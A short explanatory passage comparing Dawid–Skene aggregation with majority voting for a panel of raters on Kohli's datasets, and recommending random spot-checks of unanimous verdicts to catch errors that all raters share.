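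On Kohli's main dataset, the Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of items and the majority vote on 72.0%. On another dataset, Dawid–Skene did slightly better, with 89.5% against 88.7%. Weighting the models by their accuracy on items with known answers raised accuracy on the main dataset only to 72.2%. Known answers are therefore more useful for judging how far to trust a panel than for correcting its verdicts.

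Teams that review only the items raters disagree on will miss any mistake that all the raters make. They should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts against source material or a known answer. If 9% of those verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's panel, a careful check of 50 has a 99% chance of finding at least one.
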